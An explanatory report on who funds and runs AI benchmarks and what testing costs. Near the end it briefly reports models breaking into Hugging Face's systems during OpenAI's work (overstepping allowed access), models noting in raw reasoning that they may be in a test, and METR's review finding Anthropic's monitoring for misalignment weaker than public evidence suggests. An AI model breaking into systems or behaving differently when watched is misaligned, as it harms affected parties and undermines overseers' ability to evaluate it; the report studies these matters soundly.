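A change of weights can reverse a ranking without any change in the scores. Suppose two models have these results in the four areas:

| Area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 70 |
| Coding | 80 | 60 |
| Science | 50 | 60 |
| General | 60 | 65 |
| **Index with 25% for each area** | **62.5** | **63.8** |
| **Index with 40% for coding and 20% for each other area** | **66.0** | **63.0** |

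Model B leads when the areas count equally, but Model A leads once coding counts for more than about 29% of the combined score. Choosing equal weights is also a judgment that coding matters exactly as much as science. A software company should probably ignore the combined score and look at the coding tests.

The weights also make some questions count much more than others. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each make up 10% of the index, but CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, so one CritPt problem moves the index as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Four of the nine tests have fewer than 100 tasks, and two more have 132 or fewer. If a model passes half the tasks in GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests, chance differences in which tasks those tests include give the whole index a standard error of up to 1.5 points. A lead of a point or two may therefore depend on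 which tasks the test makers happened to choose.

Scoring rules also affect results. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks, assuming its mistakes were independent. GPT-6 Astra led the test in September with 33.2%, though most of each answer may have been right.

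AA-Briefcase compares models' work head to head and gives each model a rating like a chess player's. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a guide to the index, explains that the rating is converted by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 rating points in September, which adds about 0.6 points to its index score with the current weights. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have added 1.3 points.

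Artificial Analysis also decides when to change the tests. In 2026 it held back updates to keep the index stable during several major model launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so fast. Both decisions are reasonable, but either could change which company ranks first on launch day.

The hard part of an evaluator's job is keeping up with new models. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising a score is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for it than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the best models. An evaluator's index becomes saturated if its tests stay the same, but if it keeps replacing them, it can no longer compare this year's models with last year's. Lambert also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

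### What Artificial Analysis sells

Anyone can see Artificial Analysis' main rankings for free. More of the data costs $417 a month per person, or about $5,000 a year, according to the company's *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Large organisations can also buy strategy advice, workshops, and custom tests of models and hardware.

AI developers are among the customers. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter to "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". According to Summify's machine-generated summary of an interview, the company's founders said their two main groups of customers are AI companies that want private benchmarking and businesses that want help adopting AI.

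The company promises that providers can't pay for results, for changes to its methods or for a place on the site. But it still has a financial reason to keep developers that spend heavily on private tests as customers. Private testing could also help a developer prepare for the public ranking. If it can buy runs on tasks similar to AA-Briefcase, for example, it can find its model's weaknesses without seeing the real questions. There seems to be no public account of how much overlap the company allows between private and public tests, or of how much of its income comes from developers it ranks.

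Artificial Analysis also has investors with ties to developers. Standout, a hiring site, says the company has raised $3.5 million in total and lists backers connected with Meta, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. That is a small sum for the industry, so the investors probably matter less than the customers. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis also launched a cyber-defence index with partners including Nvidia, even though it ranks Nvidia's models and tests its chips (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

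### Vals AI

Vals AI tests whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It develops tasks with institutions in each profession and bases its scores on questions it keeps private. It has also worked with the nonprofit Code for America to build a test of whether AI can correctly answer questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme.

The company raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026), the chief executive's announcement, reports that revenue had already reached eight times the 2025 total. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited the company's test results in the documents they publish with their models, and large businesses use the results to choose which model to build on.

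Vals sells Vals Smith, which turns a customer's own code into a private coding benchmark. This kind of income creates little conflict of interest, because a bank that tests models on its own software wants accurate results, whichever model wins. Krishnan does not say how much Vals earns from developers.

Vals AI's *About Vals* criticises developers' own tests for "cherry-picked examples" and settings tuned to score well. But neither that page nor Krishnan's announcement gives a rule about paying clients, such as whether a developer can see its results early or ask Vals not to publish them. Vals may well have such rules in its contracts, and publishing them would be an easy improvement for a company that presents itself as the independent evaluator of AI.

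### Arena becomes a business

Arena, the voting leaderboard that started at Berkeley in 2023, became a company in April 2025 and was called LMArena for a time. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results and samples of the underlying votes.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | more than $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
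| June 2026 | $100 million | none announced | none announced |
| October 2026 | more than $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The January figures come from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), the June figure from The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and the October figures from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

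Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a year, so $100 million means roughly $8.3 million a month. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, has said that customers pay for what they use, which means the income can fall quickly if they stop testing. He also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale.

Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Arena's revenue grows with the number of contests, votes and prompts a customer runs. Arena therefore has a financial reason to let developers privately test many variants, a practice *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. A developer that tests 27 variants presumably pays much more than one that tests a single model.

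LMArena has paying customers, but in *New Product* it promises to keep the leaderboard free, use the same method for every model, and evaluate all publicly released models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also offers flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open models.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows a developer to test several unreleased variants under code names, see the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is finished. But once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard just before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. That rule addresses what happened with Llama 4, when Meta advertised the score of a version people couldn't download.

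A model that Arena tested before release gets only a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. This is a good safeguard against variants that scored well by luck, but the score settles only after the launch coverage has passed. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, and with 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the margin of error is still about ±22 points.

The rules do less to limit the advantage that developers can get from data. Arena removes personal details from users' conversations and shares them with the developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve their models. A frequent customer therefore gets more examples of what Arena's voters ask and like. Arena already releases some of its data, and it could reduce this advantage by publishing the same conversations for everyone after a few months.

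### Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that builds tests such as FrontierMath, runs other people's benchmarks on many models, and studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for about $50 million in larger donations since 2022. About 96% of that came from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026. No developer's fee could easily match that funding, so Epoch AI can probably afford to lose any company as a client, though losing Coefficient Giving would be much harder.

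Charitable funders can also have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, one of Epoch AI's donors, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round. Moskovitz funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, and Schmidt's organisation, Schmidt Sciences, funded Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems. There is no evidence that any of them has tried to influence a score, and Epoch AI has published results in which OpenAI's models beat Anthropic's.

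Epoch AI also accepts payment from developers. Its list of collaborations and consultations includes three projects with OpenAI related to FrontierMath, model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. The list doesn't include amounts for these and may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise rich companies.

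When choosing partners, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish, but this is one of several factors and not a requirement. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements about access to data, which matters more because it did not initially disclose OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. These rules are clearer than those of most commercial evaluators.

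Epoch AI invests some of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. They also give Epoch, which measures AI progress, a small financial interest in good news about AI. Any one benchmark score must have a tiny effect on those savings, and few other evaluators disclose their investments.

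METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests how well AI agents can carry out long tasks without help. It is best known for measuring a model's time horizon. A model has a two-hour time horizon if it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR is funded by donations and has been stricter about fees than Epoch AI. As of 2025, it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it had accepted free model access and computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits can't pay salaries, so an evaluator that loses them doesn't have to lay people off, but it may have to run fewer tests. A developer can also refuse it access to models before release. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, which suggests that this support has not stopped it from criticising the developers that provide it.

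### Which income creates which pressure?

Most of these organisations have more than one source of income, and each source creates its own pressure.

| Who pays | Where this occurs | Main pressure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the ranking | Arena, private tests at Artificial Analysis, some work at Epoch AI | Avoid upsetting large clients, sell them more tests | Fixed rules for all public models, a published client list, a limit on any one client's share of income |
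| Deployers | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | Test what businesses buy and neglect the rest, put the most useful data behind a paywall | Free basic rankings and public methods |
| Investors | Arena, Vals AI, Artificial Analysis | Grow quickly, avoid harming the investors' other companies | Disclosure of investors' stakes in ranked developers |
| Donors | Epoch AI, METR | Study what the donor cares about | Several donors, written editorial independence |

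Money from deployers creates the least direct conflict of interest, because people choosing a model generally want accurate scores. But it is hard to raise enough of it, because businesses can use a public ranking without paying. The evaluator has to sell extras instead. Artificial Analysis charges about $5,000 a year for an individual subscription and would need to sell around 20,000 of them to earn as much as Arena. Selling to a few developers with large testing budgets is a much easier way to reach that total.

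Investors can free an evaluator from relying on its customers for a while, but they eventually expect a return. Arena's valuation in October was about 31 times the $100 million in annualised revenue it had reported, which makes sense only if investors expect much higher sales. Some of that growth could come from ordinary businesses, but some would probably have to come from the developers whose models Arena ranks. Arena and Vals AI are also less separate than they look, because Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both, as well as in developers such as Mistral.

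Donors don't need sales, so they can pay for tests that no customer wants, such as tests for dangerous abilities. But donors also have favourite subjects, and an evaluator that gets nearly all its donations from one donor may avoid work which that donor thinks is pointless. This affects which tests exist more than which model scores best on them.

No public evidence shows that any of these evaluators has changed a score for a client. Outsiders could check if the companies published their clients' names and the date each started paying. Researchers could then see whether a developer's models rose on that evaluator's ranking after the payments began, relative to rankings the developer didn't pay for. The companies wouldn't have to reveal their prices.

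## What does a benchmark cost to build, and where does the money come from?

A benchmark question can cost anywhere from less than a dollar to several thousand dollars, depending mostly on who writes it. Freelancers wrote the reading questions in *QuALITY* (2021) for $2.10 each, including the hiring site's fees. Contributors to *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, collect exam questions and choose either co-authorship or payment of $0.50 to $0.70 per question. *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal work, employed 39 lawyers and doctoral students. Each question took about three hours and cost just over 100 yuan (roughly $14) in labour.

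Research mathematicians cost far more. Epoch AI's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, a job advert apparently for FrontierMath, offered $300 to $1,000 per question plus $2,000 a month. Epoch AI expected each full-time author to write 30 to 100 questions in four to six months. Over five months, the monthly payments add $100 to $333 per question, bringing the total to about $400 to $1,330. Scientific American reports a reward of $7,500 for each research-level problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve.

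| Benchmark | Price per question | Price of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE-2.0 | $0.50 | $250 |
| QuALITY | $2.10 | $1,050 |
| PLawBench | about $14 | about $7,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | $200 | $100,000 |
| FrontierMath, early questions | $400–$1,330 | $200,000–$670,000 |
| APEX | $2,500 | $1.25 million |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | $7,500 | $3.75 million |

These prices don't all cover the same work. Mercor's figure for APEX covers what it says it spent developing the tasks, while most of the others cover payments to question writers and leave out the organisers' own staff. The figure of $200 per question for Humanity's Last Exam comes from dividing the $500,000 prize pool that Scale Labs describes by the 2,500 public questions. Most of those questions earned their writers only co-authorship.

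### A budget for 500 expert questions

Writing the questions is only part of the cost. The budget below is for a test of professional work and uses Mercor's stated average rate for its experts, $90 an hour, and PLawBench's three hours per question. Vidgen and colleagues report that APEX contributors started 300 prompts and reviewers approved 200. At that rate, 500 finished questions would need about 750 drafts. An APEX task takes an expert 3.5 hours on average to complete. The other quantities are assumptions.

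| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 750 drafts × 3 hours × $90 | $202,500 |
| Checking | 750 drafts × 2 reviewers × 1 hour × $90 | $135,000 |
| Human comparison scores | 100 questions × 3 people × 3.5 hours × $90 | $94,500 |
| Checking the automatic grader | 500 answers × 0.5 hours × $90 | $22,500 |
| Engineering and management | 2 people × 6 months × $12,500 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | | **$604,500** |

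The total works out to about $1,200 per question, which is near the top of the range for early FrontierMath questions and about half the cost of an APEX task. Writing the questions accounts for only a third of that. If three people attempted all 500 questions instead of a sample of 100, the total would rise to about $980,000.

Builders can sometimes get human comparison scores cheaply. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for 4.5 hours of mathematics, with another $10,000 to be shared among the best performers. With 40 participants, that would come to $16,000. But the way a builder pays for human scores can distort them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes writing a task for HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. The contributor had to recruit a tester, and METR paid both of them more if the tester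 reported a longer time. The contributor says they were honest. But if somebody else reported eight hours for a four-hour task, a model that completed it would seem to handle longer work than it can.

Grading can cost more than everything else combined. APEX avoids most of this expense by using three language models to grade each answer against each criterion and taking the majority result, which matched human graders 89% of the time. OpenAI used human experts for the main results of GDPval. At $90 an hour, its almost 14,000 comparisons would cost at least $1.2 million, about twice the budget above.

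The builder then has to pay for repairs and replacements. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If the same share of the 500 questions each needed two more hours of expert time, the repairs would cost about $38,000. If half the questions had to be replaced every year because they had leaked or become too easy, writing and checking the new ones would add $170,000 a year.

Automation can make replacing questions almost free for some subjects. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a program that updates a set of about 6,000 questions about images in one to two hours for around $30. People checked samples and found 96% of the answers correct, which implies about 240 wrong answers in the full set. Nobody has shown that the method would work for legal advice or a new kind of mathematics problem.

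### Why the market may build too few good tests

A public benchmark is, in economic terms, a public good. One developer's use doesn't prevent another's, and the builder has no practical way to charge everyone who benefits. For example, a hospital that avoids a bad model because of a published score pays nothing to the people who wrote the questions.

The working paper *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model of this. The best investment *I* for society maximises *V* − *C*, where *V* is the benchmark's value to everybody and *C* is its cost. A private builder receives only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises α*V* − *C* and invests less.

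A builder that receives only part of a benchmark's value can spend far too little on it. Suppose, for illustration, that spending *I* dollars on a benchmark creates value of 2,000 × √*I* dollars. Value minus spending is then highest at $1 million of spending, which creates $2 million of value. A builder that pays the full cost but receives 30% of the value would do best by spending only $90,000.

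In the same model, a benchmark becomes less useful over time. A question separates leading AI models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. Its usefulness is also multiplied by 1 − *z*, where *z* measures how much developers or their models have already seen the question or trained towards it, so at *z* = 0.4 it has lost 40% of its power to separate models. Even a question kept completely secret becomes useless once every leading model can answer it, and its replacement has to be harder.

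Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of questions rises at an increasing rate as they get harder. They support this with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work. The premium over experts' normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that hard questions cost more, but not that the cost will keep rising faster as difficulty increases. micro1 also benefits if its customers believe that good experts are scarce.

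The argument for underinvestment depends on α being small, but many builders get something besides fees. Universities get citations, developers get publicity, and data companies find customers. These rewards can support many benchmarks, though they encourage tests that impress other researchers or help sell a product. Esposito and Zhang similarly expect the market to produce too many tests that flatter their makers and too few independent ones.

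### Which tests attract money?

Coding and office work attract the most commercial money. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. Their sources said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, while complex software tasks can cost $20,000 but rarely do. Coding remained a major source of demand, and demand for tasks such as filing an expense report or updating customer records was growing quickly. Some sources thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking.

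Most of that money goes to training. An employee of one environment company estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarking. Two founders said that a developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. An expert who writes good questions can therefore probably earn a company more by writing exclusive training tasks than by writing a public benchmark.

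Businesses also help build tests of the work they sell tools for. Mercor has made a legal benchmark of 1,749 tasks with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, and an accounting benchmark with Ramp, which sells financial software. Few businesses have a similar reason to pay for a test of whether a model stereotypes people.

### Who pays for outside evaluations?

Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish four ways to get an evaluation built. A government can build it or hire a contractor, a funder can give an outside group a grant, or an AI company can build it itself. When developers report on their own models, they rely mostly on evaluations they built themselves.

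*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, links each of the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to an evaluator and its funders. Developers carried out 68% internally, leaving about 166 that were not internal. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field of private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies.

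A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources pays for much of this outside work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. That threshold is easy to exceed, because a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars will appear more often than a small one even if both choose grants in the same way. Concentration also doesn't show that a funder influenced any result.

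The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. It would omit a private contract that neither side announces, or a test that a developer commissioned and then left out of its system card. Developers' true share of the funding could therefore be higher than the visible share.

Philanthropic funders have different priorities. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety and Epoch AI's main donor, invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities in 2025. Schmidt Sciences helped pay for Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. The Laude Institute, which Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski started, supports university research with money, computing power and engineers. In November 2025 it announced its first 15 "Slingshots" grants, including one for the coding test Terminal-Bench. Konwinski also co-founded the AI search company Perplexity, so Laude has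 a link to the industry.

Public and private funding can overlap. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a partnership with Coefficient Giving. Investors have much more to spend. Arena raised $200 million from them in October 2026, about four times the roughly $50 million in larger donations that Epoch AI has listed since 2022.

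### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Critics object that Coefficient Giving has personal and financial ties to Anthropic and also funds people who evaluate the company's models. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The foundation's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

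The investment is the more important tie for grants made today. Karnofsky left the foundation in 2024, before joining Anthropic, although former colleagues may still know and trust him. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticizes the foundation at length but says it found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced a grant. It objects instead that nothing would prevent such influence.

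Some of the newsletter's figures are unreliable. It first gives $336 million as the foundation's spending on AI safety since 2017, or 30–40% of all the funding the newsletter could trace. Later it gives the same amount as the foundation's spending on all causes since 2011. The second description can't be right if, as the newsletter also reports, the foundation expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 alone. The newsletter then describes a possible $37.8 billion in donations from Anthropic's founders as roughly seven times the $336 million, but it is more than 100 times as much.

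Some evidence also suggests that evaluators with these ties can be critical. Epoch AI has published results in which OpenAI's models beat Anthropic's. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, has lowered Anthropic's score even though SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic still ranks first in those ratings, so a sceptic could call the criticism mild. METR has looked for other donors, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, but still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

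A better test of bias would compare Anthropic's rank on benchmarks that Coefficient Giving funded with its rank on similar benchmarks with other funders. The foundation could also publish who took part in each grant decision and whether anyone with a tie to Anthropic stepped aside.

Concentration would be a problem even without those ties. The founder of Coordinal Research, whose $1 million request Coefficient Giving declined, said the field has "effectively one big funder". A rejected applicant is not neutral, but Coefficient Giving has itself published a post arguing that AI safety needs more funders. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Organisations sometimes record a multi-year grant in a single year, so these figures may exaggerate the drop, but Redwood's assets also fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

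Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. More donors might also widen the range of subjects that benchmarks test, because a foundation worried about catastrophes will mostly fund tests of catastrophic risks, even if its staff treat every company fairly.

### The social effects that few people measure

Developers report little about their models' effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. It scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

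First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because the team found third-party studies by searching for these subjects. A paper about bias was included because it had evaluated bias, while a developer's report could score zero for not mentioning it. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation.

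Comparing reporting over time avoids part of that problem. First-party reporting on environmental costs averaged at least 2 in the second and third quarters of 2022, but only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. An interviewee from one company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but that trend is less clear, because the average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the next, and some quarters include only a few models.

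Working conditions get the least attention. Only 8% of the developers' reports, about 15 of 186, mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation, and third parties published almost nothing on it. Both groups gave relatively detailed results on sensitive content such as hate speech, which interviewees linked to companies' fear of reputational damage.

More money would help with only some of these gaps. A foundation could pay outsiders to build a better test of bias, because they can run it on a model's answers. But outsiders can't work out how much electricity a training run used, or what a contractor paid its moderators, unless the developer releases the records. One of the ten developer representatives the team interviewed said evaluations often happen only if they support product adoption, affect business results or satisfy a regulation.

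## What does an outsider need in order to test a model?

Besides good test questions, an outsider needs software to run the test, money to pay for the model's answers, access to the right version of the model, and permission to test it. Software is the easiest to get because the main tools are free. Developers control much of the rest, since they set the prices, decide who can use which model, and write the terms of service.

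### Software

A harness turns each test item into a prompt, often with instructions or a few solved examples, and sends it to the model with settings such as the maximum length of the answer. If the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the harness runs a loop. The model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a program, and the harness carries it out on an isolated computer, returns the result and waits for the next request. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The harness then finds the final answer in the output, scores it and averages the results.

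Harnesses can differ at any of these stages. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compared scores from two harnesses on MMLU, the large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Harness | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 64% | 57% |
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (2023 version) | 49% | 53% |

HELM checked whether the model's most probable next word was the letter of the right option. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option and counted the most probable option as its answer. With the same models and questions, LLaMA won under the first method and Falcon under the second. Few commercial APIs reveal the probabilities that the second method needs, so evaluators of closed models usually have the model write out its answer.

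Scoring can also go wrong in simpler ways. On the original airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

| Tool | Who maintains it | Main source of money | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, a nonprofit, with volunteers | Donations and grants, some from AI companies | In use |
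| HELM | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | University research funding | In use |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | In use |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Closed in March 2025 |

Hugging Face paid to run EleutherAI's harness on more than 13,000 open models for its Open LLM Leaderboard. The team closed the leaderboard because its tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage people to improve models in directions that no longer mattered. Anyone can use and change the three harnesses for free. Other institutions maintain similar tools, including China's OpenCompass.

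### A shared record of results

Free software doesn't help much if evaluators save their results in incompatible formats or publish only the final score. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, has created a shared format called Every Eval Ever. Evaluators can convert logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into this format, so one team can build on another's results without paying to repeat the run.

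*Evaluation Cards* combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics test MATH can trace the figure to a run by Artificial Analysis on MATH-500, one version of the test. According to the EvalEval Coalition, the site never estimates missing scores and keeps developers' results separate from outsiders'.

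In the database, 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat them, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. This figure makes reporting look somewhat worse than it is, because some models don't let users set the temperature, and some settings may have been reported but not copied into the database.

Independent checks are rare as well. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer usually has no second measurement to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, which may explain some of these differences, especially on short tests.

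### Money

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The basic cost of a test is:

cost = tasks × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the evaluator runs each one five times. Each attempt uses 1 million input tokens at $3 per million and 50,000 output tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $3.75 per attempt and $9,375 for one model. Comparing ten models would cost almost $94,000.

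An agent can use a million input tokens on one task because its harness usually sends the whole history again at every step. Fifty steps with an average history of 20,000 tokens add up to a million. Many providers charge less for repeated text. If 90% of the input were repeated and cost a tenth of the usual price, the test would cost $3,300 per model.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks for Princeton University's leaderboard of the same name, at a total cost of about $40,000. Runs averaged less than $2 each, but some tests cost far more than others. Testing one agent on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, could cost up to $2,829.

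Most of that $40,000 paid for single attempts. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because agents are unreliable. In one τ-bench result, an agent's success rate was 60% on a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. By April 2026, the Princeton team had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

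Researchers have found ways to cut these costs, but they save much less on agents than on simple questions. On some older benchmarks, evaluators can get nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing power. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that testing one agent on eight benchmarks from the Princeton leaderboard costs a median of about $800. Using only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little effect on the ranking. Choosing those tasks requires results from earlier agents, so the method doesn't help with the first run of a new benchmark.

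A large study can now cost much more than the Princeton project did. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a November study of harnesses for AI models that control robots, used API calls worth over $120,000 at list prices for more than 470,000 trial runs. It also used more than 28,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would add about $70,000 at $2.50 an hour.

An outsider with less money can wait for testing to become cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely tests of new reasoning models could cost millions of dollars a year, but adds that the same abilities soon become much cheaper to run. By then, though, many people may already be using the model, so a warning about a dangerous ability would come late.

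### Access

An outsider can run an open-weight model on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer can't change that copy. Outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's API or a company that resells access, and they normally can't test an unreleased model without an invitation.

Developers can give invited evaluators more than early access. In the one-month assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit test unreleased models and read their raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ordinary customers often see only a summary of this text or none of it, so they may not notice when a model guesses the right answer or writes that it might be in a test.

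A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing a dated version, if the developer offers one, but that version may later disappear. Developers can also change the safety filters around a model, which an outsider may notice only because the model starts refusing more questions.

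Rate limits, which cap how much text a customer can process per minute, can make a test impractical even if the evaluator can pay for it. The $9,375 test above uses about 2.6 billion tokens. It would take 22 hours at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 18 days at a limit of 100,000. An evaluator with two weeks of pre-release access could not finish at the lower limit and would have to drop tasks or attempts.

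An evaluator with only API access can't tell whether the test questions were in the model's training data, or how well the developer supervises the AI agents that its own staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside tests have relied on this kind of access, although many risks depend on a company's internal systems. Even evaluators working on site may lack basic access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but they couldn't question the model involved.

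Readers often can't tell what access an evaluator had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed various details, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored 0 on how they were chosen and paid. The sample is small and the reports are fairly old, but evaluators could add this information with almost no effort.

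### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outsider can also review a developer's evidence without testing the model. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals that people did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

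Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review shows how much the choice of evidence matters. Some examples appeared only in the internal report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could also have formed too favourable an impression, as readers of the public version would have, if Anthropic's staff had left a bad result out of the internal version too. A reviewer who relies on one document can find gaps in its argument but may not notice missing evidence.

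Other reviews have used more material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In a May 2026 review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. This suggests that a reviewer needs its own sources as well as access to the developer's.

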